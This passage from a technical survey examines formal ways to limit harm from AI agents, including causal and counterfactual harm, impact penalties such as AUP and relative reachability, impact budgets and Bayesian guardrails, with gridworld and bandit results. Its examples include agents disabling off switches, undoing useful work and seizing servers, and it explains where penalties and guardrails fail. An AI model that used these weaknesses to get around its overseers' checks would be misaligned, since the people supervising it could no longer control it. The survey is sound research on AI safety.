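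The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from the many counterexamples to the comparative account that harm was a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) try to rescue the concept of harm by changing two parts of the comparative definition. They replace the default action with a *default utility*, the level of wellbeing a person could reasonably expect. They also require that the action actually caused the bad outcome, partly to handle cases where something else would have caused it anyway.

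Under one definition, an action harms someone if the outcome gives that person less than the default utility, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The test for causation is whether changing the action changes the outcome, and other facts can be held fixed at their actual values during the test.

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a stationary vehicle on a motorway. The crash is 8 seconds away, and the driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is mildly injured, but he would have been badly injured if it had done nothing. If the default action is doing nothing, the simple counterfactual formula gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the stationary vehicle. Given that fact, Bob would have been unhurt if the car hadn't steered into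 the fence, so steering caused his injury, and the car harmed him if the default utility is that of an uninjured driver.

They call harm *strict* only when the alternative wouldn't have been even worse, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob can reply that the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he's right, and the model includes that option, the harm is strict. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle their dispute.

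Beckers and colleagues also object to measuring harm against a default action. If the default is to follow the clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them does no harm by definition, even when the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug. This seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not a judgement about what the doctor ought to have done. Someone who wants to know whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no treatment. This reply works, but it makes a harm figure meaningless until someone states the baseline.

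The two definitions also give different results for the treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (2023), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20% under the causal definition, while the counterfactual formula gives 0% and 10%. The 16% comes from the 20% of patients who die after treatment 1, four in five of whom would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 2 directly kills 20% of patients, and the causal definition counts all of these deaths, even though the disease would have killed half of these patients anyway. Richens and colleagues object that doctors normally measure a drug's harm against no treatment, not against the best drug for each patient.

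### Measuring the amount and adding it up

To measure how much harm an action caused, Beckers and colleagues take the default utility or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, and subtract the utility of the actual outcome. If several alternatives qualify, they use the one that gives the largest harm. Suppose a waiter can expect a $20 tip, but the customer has only $5 and can't get more. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4 rather than $19, because she could have left at most $5.

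When the outcome is uncertain, the simplest method is to average the harm over the possible outcomes. The result depends heavily on the default utility. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery has a 90% chance of restoring her to full health, a utility of 1, and a 10% chance of killing her, a utility of 0.

| Default utility | Expected harm of the drug | Expected harm of surgery |
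|---|---|---|
| 1 (full health) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 (stable on the drug) | 0 | 0.05 |

Surgery is less harmful if she expects full health, and the drug is less harmful if she is used to her condition. Surgery has the higher expected utility in both cases.

Beckers and colleagues argue that comparing choices by expected harm sometimes conflicts with what people want. In their example, driving at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. They score a fast, safe trip at 1, a slow, safe one at 0.9 and a death at minus 1 million. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 1 at full speed and 0.6 at the lower speed, yet most people prefer cars that drive at the limit. They propose weighting the probabilities as people seem to, which here means treating a one-in-a-million chance as zero. This is a poor way to limit the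 worst harm an agent can do, because it ignores the rare disasters the limit is meant to prevent, though it may describe drivers accurately.

Adding up harm over several people raises a question of fairness, but even a simple sum of harms avoids some unpleasant conclusions of maximising utility. If a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs, total utility favours killing him. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, then of the two choices, only killing him causes harm.

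Adding up harm across people leaves out how it is distributed. If a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, the total is the same whether they are scattered at random or all live in one neighbourhood. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty if the average harm in some group exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin. If all 1,000 victims live in a neighbourhood of 2,000 people, its average harm is 0.5, compared with 0.01 overall. Anyone using this method has to list the protected groups in advance and choose the penalty and the margin.

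### From a measure to a single-step bound

Both groups use harm to choose between actions. A developer can turn either measure into a limit on a single action by forbidding any action whose expected harm exceeds a cap, or any action whose worst-case harm does. Alice's investment illustrates how much these two rules differ. The default is to leave it alone, and the figures come from the counterfactual formula.

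| Assistant's action | Expected harm | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Add $10 through the clever trade | $0 | $0 |
| Multiply the investment by 7 | $50 | No limit |
| Cancel the investment | $51 | No limit |
| Multiply the investment by 20 | $158 | No limit |

A $50 cap on expected harm allows the assistant to multiply the investment by seven, even though Alice has about a 16% chance of a loss and any loss would be seven times as large. The same cap forbids cancelling the investment, because Alice would miss gains she would otherwise have made, and the expected harm is slightly more than $50. A cap on the worst outcome allows only the trade or leaving the investment alone, since a normal distribution has no largest gain or loss.

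"Worst outcome" is ambiguous here too. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 for a patient the doctor knows nothing about. If she dies, the formula gives a harm of 0.5, because she might have died without the treatment. But if she would have lived without it, the harm was 1. A cap of 0.6 on the formula's output would therefore allow a treatment that kills some people who would otherwise have lived.

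A penalty does not guarantee that harm stays below a limit. With λ = 10, Alice's assistant still multiplies her investment by 20, because the extra return outweighs the penalty. A cap on harm would prevent this regardless of the return.

For agents that act repeatedly, Richens and colleagues suggest comparing the reward at each step with the reward the default action would have earned from the same state. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly defines a harm rate, the share of people who are worse off at a given step than they would have been under another action, and a harm value, the expected loss at that step. These measures leave out losses that appear later, such as those from deleting the only backup. To include them, the developer has to count later consequences as part of the outcome and, like Christiano, state who acts in the meantime.

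### What anyone computing it has to know

The counterfactual formula needs a causal model detailed enough to show what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Experiments don't normally reveal this. A randomised trial measures how many patients recover under each treatment, but each patient receives only one, so nobody observes who would have recovered under the other (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025, *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*). The trial can therefore give only a range for the share of patients harmed.

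Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm when the causal model is unknown. The share of patients harmed can't exceed either the share who die after treatment or the share who would recover untreated. For treatment 2, the smaller of these is 20%. This figure is safe to use with a cap because the true harm can't be higher. But the upper limit for treatment 1 is also 20%, since the two treatments have the same recovery rate. Without the causal model, the definition no longer distinguishes the two treatments, which was the reason for introducing it, and a 10% cap would forbid treatment 1 even though it harms nobody.

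A simulator is an exception, because researchers can rerun it with the same random factors and a different action. Observers can also infer roughly how much harm an AI system expects from its own decisions, according to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), though this measures the system's beliefs, not the actual harm.

Sawant and Stensrud also object to measures that count how many people are worse off but not by how much. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones would. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment would. Suppose a hospital approves any change that leaves at most half of patients worse off than its current default, then makes the new treatment the default. It could switch from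 no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics fail its test when compared with no treatment. The formula used by Richens and colleagues accounts for the size of each loss and can't rank actions in a circle if the default is fixed, but the problem returns if someone keeps moving the default.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which a trial can estimate without individual counterfactuals. But this comparison makes treatments 1 and 2 equal again. Someone who cares about the difference between failing to save a patient and killing one therefore needs a measure that is harder to estimate.

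Data cannot determine the default either. If a doctor leaves a patient untreated, the expected harm is zero when the default is no treatment, but 0.3 when the default is to follow guidelines that require treatment 1. Richens and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, and Beckers and colleagues say the same about their default utility. But an AI agent's developer may be the one who chooses its default. Under the counterfactual formula, the default action always has zero harm, so a developer who makes the agent's usual behaviour the default will measure no harm from it, whatever damage it does.

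## The limit as change in what remains achievable

Christiano's ρ and the measures of harm all require someone to assign values to outcomes. This is manageable when the outcome is a patient's recovery or an account balance. It's much harder for an agent with wide access, because its developers would have to list everything people care about, including things nobody thinks to mention. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit how much an agent changes the world. If it changes very little, most of what people value should survive, even if the developers never specified it.

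An *impact measure* is a formula that scores how much an action changes the world, usually without a full account of what people want. *Side effects* are changes that the agent's task didn't require.

### The world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider a very powerful AI whose only goal is to filter spam. It could succeed by shutting down the internet. Its designers could forbid this, but then they would have to forbid the next disastrous solution too, and the list would grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein would prefer an AI that filters the messages and otherwise leaves the world roughly as it was. They write its objective as

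U = u − μR.

Here u is the AI's score on its task, R is its impact, and μ (mu) sets how heavily impact counts against it.

One proposal is to measure an AI's impact by comparison with a world in which it was never successfully switched on. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives. The AI predicts the future given X and given not-X, and the difference between the two predictions, R, is the measure of impact.

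Any action moves atoms about, so the predictions have to ignore small details. Armstrong and Levinstein describe each possible world by a huge list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. With millions or billions of entries, an AI could hardly gain much power without disturbing some of them. If V is one complete set of values for the list, then

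R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|.

Using probabilities keeps freak accidents from affecting the score much. Suppose an AI makes a voter's breakfast, and that breakfast happens to decide a very close election. The AI couldn't have predicted the result, so R hardly changes.

This version of R can also miss enormous changes. Suppose the world without the AI is equally likely to match any of a million lists of values, and the world with the AI is equally likely to match any of a million other lists. The two sets of lists don't overlap, but no list's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the formula, and adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would fix this case.

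R also covers everything the AI does after it starts, so it can't tell us the impact of one action.

### Reachable states and attainable goals

Later researchers replaced the list of measurements with the agent's options. They worked mostly with *gridworlds*, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent at each step for the difference between the current state and a baseline state. If the difference is measured by how hard it would be to return to the baseline, an agent that has broken one vase already receives the maximum penalty, because it can never return. It can then break another 99 vases without increasing the penalty.

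Their alternative, *relative reachability*, considers every state of the environment. Let reach(x, y) be the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the fastest route from x to y and γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. A nearby state scores almost 1 and an unreachable one scores 0. The penalty is

the average, over all states z, of max(0, reach(baseline, z) − reach(current, z)).

Breaking 100 vases now costs more than breaking one, because it puts more states out of reach.

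Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider goals instead of states. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, it becomes worse at making everything the machine could make. The goal its designers really had in mind probably suffers along with the rest, even if they never managed to write it down. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) therefore uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve them:

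Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a0)|.

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and a0 is the option of doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less.

The units of these rewards are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by Scale(s), the sum of all the Q_i(s, a0). The agent's reward for an action becomes

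R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

R is now the reward for the task, and λ has the same role as μ. Relative reachability is roughly the special case that has one auxiliary goal for each state and counts only the losses.

AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve goals, to discourage it from blocking its off switch. If an agent expects to be turned off, blocking the switch would increase its ability to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would still allow the agent to do this. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every difference can also hinder desirable changes.

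The formula measures the agent's own abilities, which are only a proxy for what people can achieve. This proxy can be inaccurate, for example if the agent builds a second agent whose powers don't count as its own.

### Three baselines

An impact measure needs a baseline, and researchers have used three. Suppose an office agent moves a file at 9:00, a colleague edits a document at 10:00, and the agent sends an email at 11:00.

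| Baseline | State used for comparison | Changes in the 11:00 score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The office before 9:00 | The move, the edit and the email |
| Inaction throughout | The office if the agent had done nothing all day | The move and the email |
| Inaction for the latest step | The office if the agent had moved the file but not sent the email | The email |

The starting-state baseline counts other people's changes against the agent and can reward it for preventing them, which researchers call *interference*. The inaction-throughout baseline avoids this, but it still counts the 9:00 move against the agent at later steps and can reward it for undoing useful work, which is called *offsetting*. Only the last baseline measures the effect of one action, because both sides of the comparison share the same history up to the latest step and earlier actions cancel out. Christiano's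 expectation starts just before the step for the same reason.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, so doing nothing has zero impact, just as the default action has zero harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent isn't penalised for damage that the crash would also have caused, such as spilt coffee. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it's hard to define such a baseline for every task.

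Choosing a baseline doesn't determine how to count an action's delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact right after the action, and by the time it falls off the end and breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for a while, and compares this with what would happen if it did nothing from the start of the step.

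Rollouts can change the penalty a lot. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is switched on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps to disable its off switch. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling it immediately is 1, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal could still disable it on the next step. With a rollout, the comparison assumes that the agent does nothing and gets switched off, so the penalty is 250.

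Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a case that rollouts don't fix. An agent has to open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the broken vase counts against the agent when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Christiano's definition counts almost no loss when the agent opens the door, since an aligned system would then close it, and counts the loss of the vase when the agent leaves the door open.

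Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the task instead. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, but the measure no longer isolates one action.

### A small gridworld by hand

Turner worked through a small example in a 2018 proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. An agent stands next to a bucket of paint and above a closet with a one-way door. It can do nothing, knock over the bucket or enter the closet, and it can't reach the bucket from inside the closet. The four auxiliary goals are a painted floor, a clean floor, being in the closet and being outside it. Each is worth 1 if achieved and 0 otherwise.

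If the agent does nothing for a step, it can still achieve any of the four. After it spills the paint, it can no longer have a clean floor, so one of the four values falls from 1 to 0 and the average change is 0.25. After it enters the closet, it can neither paint the floor nor be outside, so the average change is 0.5.

The other measures are just as easy to calculate. The world has four possible states, since the floor is clean or painted and the agent is inside or outside the closet. The agent can reach all four at the start, two after spilling the paint, and one after entering the closet. The figures below ignore how long each state takes to reach.

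| Action | Starting state out of reach | Share of states lost | Average change in attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spill the paint | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Enter the closet | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The simplest measure scores both actions as equally bad, while the other two score the closet as worse. None of the three measures depends on whether anybody wants the floor painted.

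But the result depends on the list of goals. If we remove the clean floor from the list, spilling the paint counts as having no impact. Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency*, a review of these methods, that no useful measure can be wholly free of values. They describe an AI that discovers that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Somebody has to decide that people matter more than orbits, either directly or through the choice of auxiliary goals. This is still less work than writing a complete utility function, and AUP's success with random goals suggests that the choice may not need to be very precise.

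### Why a penalty isn't a limit

As with the penalty on harm, a large enough reward can outweigh any of these penalties. Suppose a database agent can archive old records, for a reward of 6 and an impact of 1, or take over every server in the company, for a reward of 100 and an impact of 20. Doing nothing scores 0.

| Weight on impact (μ) | Score for archiving | Score for taking over | Agent's choice |
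|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 80 | Take over |
| 4.9 | 1.1 | 2 | Take over |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | −10 | Archive |
| 7 | −1 | −40 | Do nothing |

The agent does its job only if the weight is between about 4.95 and 6. If the takeover were worth 200, no weight would work, because the agent would either take over or do nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if a designer starts with a huge μ and lowers it gradually, the AI could go straight from inactivity to something dangerous.

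AUP's scaled penalty has the same weakness. An action that leaves the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal has a ratio of 1, so its penalty is λ, and any reward above λ outweighs it. This happened in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, where reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to achieve anything more. The reward was 1 and λ was 0.67, so the agent still gained 0.33 by finishing. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

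One repair is to bound the reward. If nothing can be worth more than 10, the takeover scores at most 10 − 20μ, and archiving scores highest for any weight between about 0.21 and 6. Armstrong and Levinstein require a bounded u for this reason.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, goes further and ranks low impact strictly above the task. His version of AUP also works for agents that can't observe everything, because it compares the agent's expectations before and after an action. If the task's utility lies between −B and B, and the mildest impact that counts has size c, the weight on impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, it must be more than 200 times. Even the largest possible gain on the task then can't outweigh the mildest impact that counts. But an agent that has to minimise impact first may not get much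 work done.

The other repair is to cap the impact. If the database agent can't take any action with an impact above 5, it archives the records, however much the takeover is worth. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty because constraints can be too rigid. For example, a rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid making an omelette, since the agent can't put the eggs back together. A cap on a measure that distinguishes small impacts from large ones avoids this problem, because it can be set high enough to allow broken eggs and low enough to forbid setting fire to the kitchen.

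Turner's 2018 proposal uses a bounded reward to turn the penalty into a cap. The *impact unit* is the measured impact of something trivial, such as telling a machine to make one paperclip. The designer gives the agent a budget of N units, and the agent scores a single action as

u − Penalty / (N × impact unit),

where u is between 0 and 1. If the penalty is more than N units, the score is below zero. Doing nothing always scores at least zero, so the agent never takes the action.

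In the paint example, suppose the agent's goal is a painted floor, the unit is 0.5 and N is 1. Spilling the paint scores 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Entering the closet scores 0 − 0.5/0.5 = −1. The agent therefore spills the paint and then does nothing. If N were 0.4, the budget would be 0.2 and spilling the paint would score −0.25, so the agent would leave the bucket alone.

The agent also has to keep track of its past penalties, or it could use most of its budget on a plan that fails and then try again with a full budget. Turner counts past penalties against any plan that involves further action, until the end of a long fixed period. He suggests starting with a small N and raising it slowly until the agent is useful, though nobody would know in advance which new plans a larger budget allows.

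Turner's budget does give a single-step bound, but a narrower one than Christiano's ρ, which covers every output a system could produce, including the worst output of a badly trained one. The budget covers only the actions an agent would choose if it estimated its impact correctly and actually maximised this score. A developer who relies on it has to show that the trained agent does both, and developers who could easily show that kind of thing would have less need for a limit.

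### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in three main gridworlds. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the intended behaviour and 0 meant the behaviour the test was designed to catch.

In the first gridworld, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 because the agents took the sushi off the belt. In the second, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from a belt. When the baseline was inaction throughout, the standard version of relative reachability scored 0 because the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back to be broken. In the third, the agent has to push a box out of its way without getting the box stuck in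 a corner. The simple test of whether the agent could return to the baseline scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

Both measures did well in all three gridworlds when the baseline was the agent doing nothing at the latest step. But Krakovna and colleagues chose each penalty's weight by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best true performance. A real developer couldn't do this without already having a measure of what people want.

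Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid, and 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent earned 1 point for finishing its task. It lost 2 points, on a score it couldn't see, if it caused the side effect. In the table, "yes" means the agent achieved the best available outcome.

| Agent | Doesn't trap a crate | Doesn't hit a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Saves a vase for good | Lets a pallet reach a person |
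|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The table is better evidence for AUP's baseline and its use of absolute changes than for its use of goals instead of states. The relative reachability agent used inaction throughout as its baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted absolute changes. The planning agents, which included every version of AUP except the one without rollouts, also had a perfect model of their environment.

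The finding that five random goals were enough to protect the crate supports the idea behind AUP more directly. If the agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, it would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate.

### SafeLife

These gridworlds have only dozens of states. Wainwright and Eckersley built a much harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. They wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

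Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) attempted this in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but its reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had not disturbed them.

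Learning 30 auxiliary goals in an environment with billions of states would have taken far too long, so the researchers used one. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this meaningless goal. In the standard tasks, it then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty. The comparison agent used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with no penalty.

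| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler method that penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. This agent caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of the tasks where little else changed, but it consistently earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward.

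It's surprising that preserving one arbitrary goal worked, and nobody fully understands why. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, although extra goals had helped in the small gridworlds. The agent became more cautious when the penalty's weight was five times the standard, and it stopped moving at still higher weights.

These figures are averages over whole episodes. An agent with 39% of the usual side effects could still take one action as destructive as anything PPO does, and the experiment set no cap that would stop it. The penalty also affects only what the agent learns, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training. The experiments are good evidence that AUP reduces ordinary damage, but they provide little evidence about the worst action.

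### Later versions and a bound for every goal

In the paper with the open door, Krakovna and colleagues propose that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. They therefore reward the agent for remaining able to complete an unknown future task, but only to the extent that it could have completed the task after following the baseline. When chance plays no part, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced AUP's attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusted λ while the agent runs.

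A short theorem in the SafeLife paper comes closest to a single-step bound that needs no values. Suppose a goal pays between 0 and 1 in each state, and the agent can certainly return to its earlier state within k steps. Even if it earns nothing on the way back, it can then carry on as before. The action therefore can't reduce the attainable utility of *any* such goal by more than

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).

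With γ = 0.97, the value used in SafeLife, the limits are as follows.

| Steps needed to undo the action | Largest possible loss for any goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 31.7 |
| Can't be undone | 33.3 |

A developer could use this limit without knowing which goal is the right one. For example, if engineers can always restore a database within ten steps, the limit applies to both the company's goals and its patients' goals, as long as each goal fits the 0-to-1 scale and the restoration returns everything to its earlier state. Restoring a database doesn't do that if somebody has already read the records. The theorem also assumes that someone actually reverses the action, much as Christiano's definition assumes aligned behaviour afterwards. For an action that nobody can undo, the bound is 33.3, which is the highest total score possible under any goal.

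## The limit as a probability of harm under uncertainty

The definitions so far all measure the size of a loss, whether in utility, harm or lost options. Another approach limits the probability of a harmful event. Somebody names an event that must not happen, such as "the agent deletes records that nobody can restore", and sets a maximum probability for it, such as 1%. A safeguard then blocks any action that is more likely than that to lead to the event.

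Limiting the probability of a named event avoids some hard questions of value. A hospital and its patients may never agree on what a lost medical history is worth, but they can agree that nobody should lose one. However, an event either happens or doesn't, so losing one record counts the same as losing a million. A developer can reduce this problem by naming several events and setting a lower probability limit for the worse ones.

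### A judge who labels behaviour

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano treats harm as an event. A judge reads a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, and labels it catastrophic or not. The judge might be a quality analyst or, for a powerful AI system, a team of people and other AIs. Judging takes time, so the agent can't ask for a label before it acts in the real world. But the judge can label invented transcripts during training, so the agent can start learning about catastrophes before it takes any real actions.

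The judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a plausible situation. One commenter pointed out that if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, then for every terrible outcome, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. No agent could be safe by that standard, but Christiano's model assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript.

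With unlimited labels, developers could train the agent by trying it in every possible environment, penalising it for each catastrophic transcript, and repeating until there are none left. In practice, there are far too many environments. Christiano instead proposed using a second AI to search for situations where the agent fails, though he didn't think this would be enough on its own.

### The most cautious plausible theory

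A safeguard could instead estimate the risk of each action just before the agent takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and calls such a safeguard a *guardrail*.

They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories of the world. Every theory fits the evidence and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the result may be lower than the true risk. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the result is at least as high as the true risk, because one member's estimate is correct.

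In practice, some theories are more credible than others, so the guardrail also uses each theory's *posterior probability*, which combines how likely the theory seemed beforehand with how well it predicted the data. Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files, and there are three theories about the backup.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
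| The backup works | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The backup misses recent files | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| The backup has failed | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The products add up to an average risk of about 2.8%, so a guardrail that used the average with a 5% limit would allow the deletion. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the theory with the largest product and use its estimate of harm. Under the second theory, which has the largest product here, the risk is 20%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

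Their Proposition 3.3 gives conditions under which this estimate is high enough. Let H = 1 mean that harm occurs, x the situation and the proposed action, D the data, τ\* (tau) the true theory and τ̃ the theory with the largest product. Once there is enough data,

P(H = 1 | x, τ\*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D).

The proof relies on the true theory having the highest posterior probability once there is enough data. Another theory can then have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm. In the example, the true theory might be that the backup has failed, which would make the 20% estimate far too low. This is consistent with the proposition, because the data haven't yet made the true theory the most probable one. The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough.

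The proposition also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed source. An agent's observations usually aren't, because its choices affect what it sees next. Proposition 4.5 drops this assumption and uses a set of plausible theories. The guardrail lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives. In the backup example, that probability is 0.1% when α is 0.5, 20% when α is 0.05, and 90% when α is 0.005.

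Let P(τ\*) be the probability that the true theory had before any data came in. If α is less than δ × P(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(H = 1 | x, τ\*, D) ≤ the largest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) among the theories kept,

for every action at every step. The proof uses a fact about Bayesian updating. Misleading data can lower the true theory's probability, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Otherwise it always stays above α, so the true theory remains in the set.

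This protection requires the guardrail to be very cautious. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in 1,000 and we want 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.00001. The guardrail then has to consider theories with a posterior of about one in 100,000, and one of them will often predict disaster.

Both propositions work with any definition of harm that can be stated as a yes-or-no event. For example, H could mean that a patient's counterfactual harm exceeds some amount. Both also require the true theory to be among those considered. Neither result protects against a failed backup, for instance, if none of the guardrail's theories include that possibility.

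### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a *bandit*, a problem modelled on a slot machine with several arms. Theirs had ten arms, each with a random set of up to ten features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features on a hidden list, and each pull added random noise. The agent knew the arms' features and had to infer the list from its rewards. It favoured arms it expected to give high rewards.

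If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with several limits on the probability of an explosion, which they called a death.

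| How the guardrail estimated the risk | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost none with a strict limit, many with a 10% limit | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Average over all theories | None with a strict limit, many with a looser one | Generally lower than with the true probabilities |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Many | Higher at first, but early deaths reduced it at a 10% limit |
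| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low |
| Theory with the largest product | Few | Low |

Even perfect knowledge of the risks didn't prevent deaths at the 10% limit, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has about a 93% chance of dying.

The guardrails in the last two rows prevented deaths by rejecting almost everything. This is a problem for the theory, because its guarantee needs a very small α. There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so Proposition 4.5 guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. Intermediate values of α let the agent do more but performed no better overall than simple averaging.

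The researchers also checked how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. This happened much more often than the theory guarantees, but when α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Most of the overestimates were for safer actions. A developer who measured only the overall rate could therefore approve a guardrail that fails on the most dangerous actions.

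Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, like the mentors in the work on irreversible actions.

### The rise in log-odds

A limit on the probability of harm can block actions that make harm less likely. If a patient has a 30% chance of dying without treatment and a 10% chance with it, a guardrail with a 5% limit rejects the treatment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring how much an action increases the risk.

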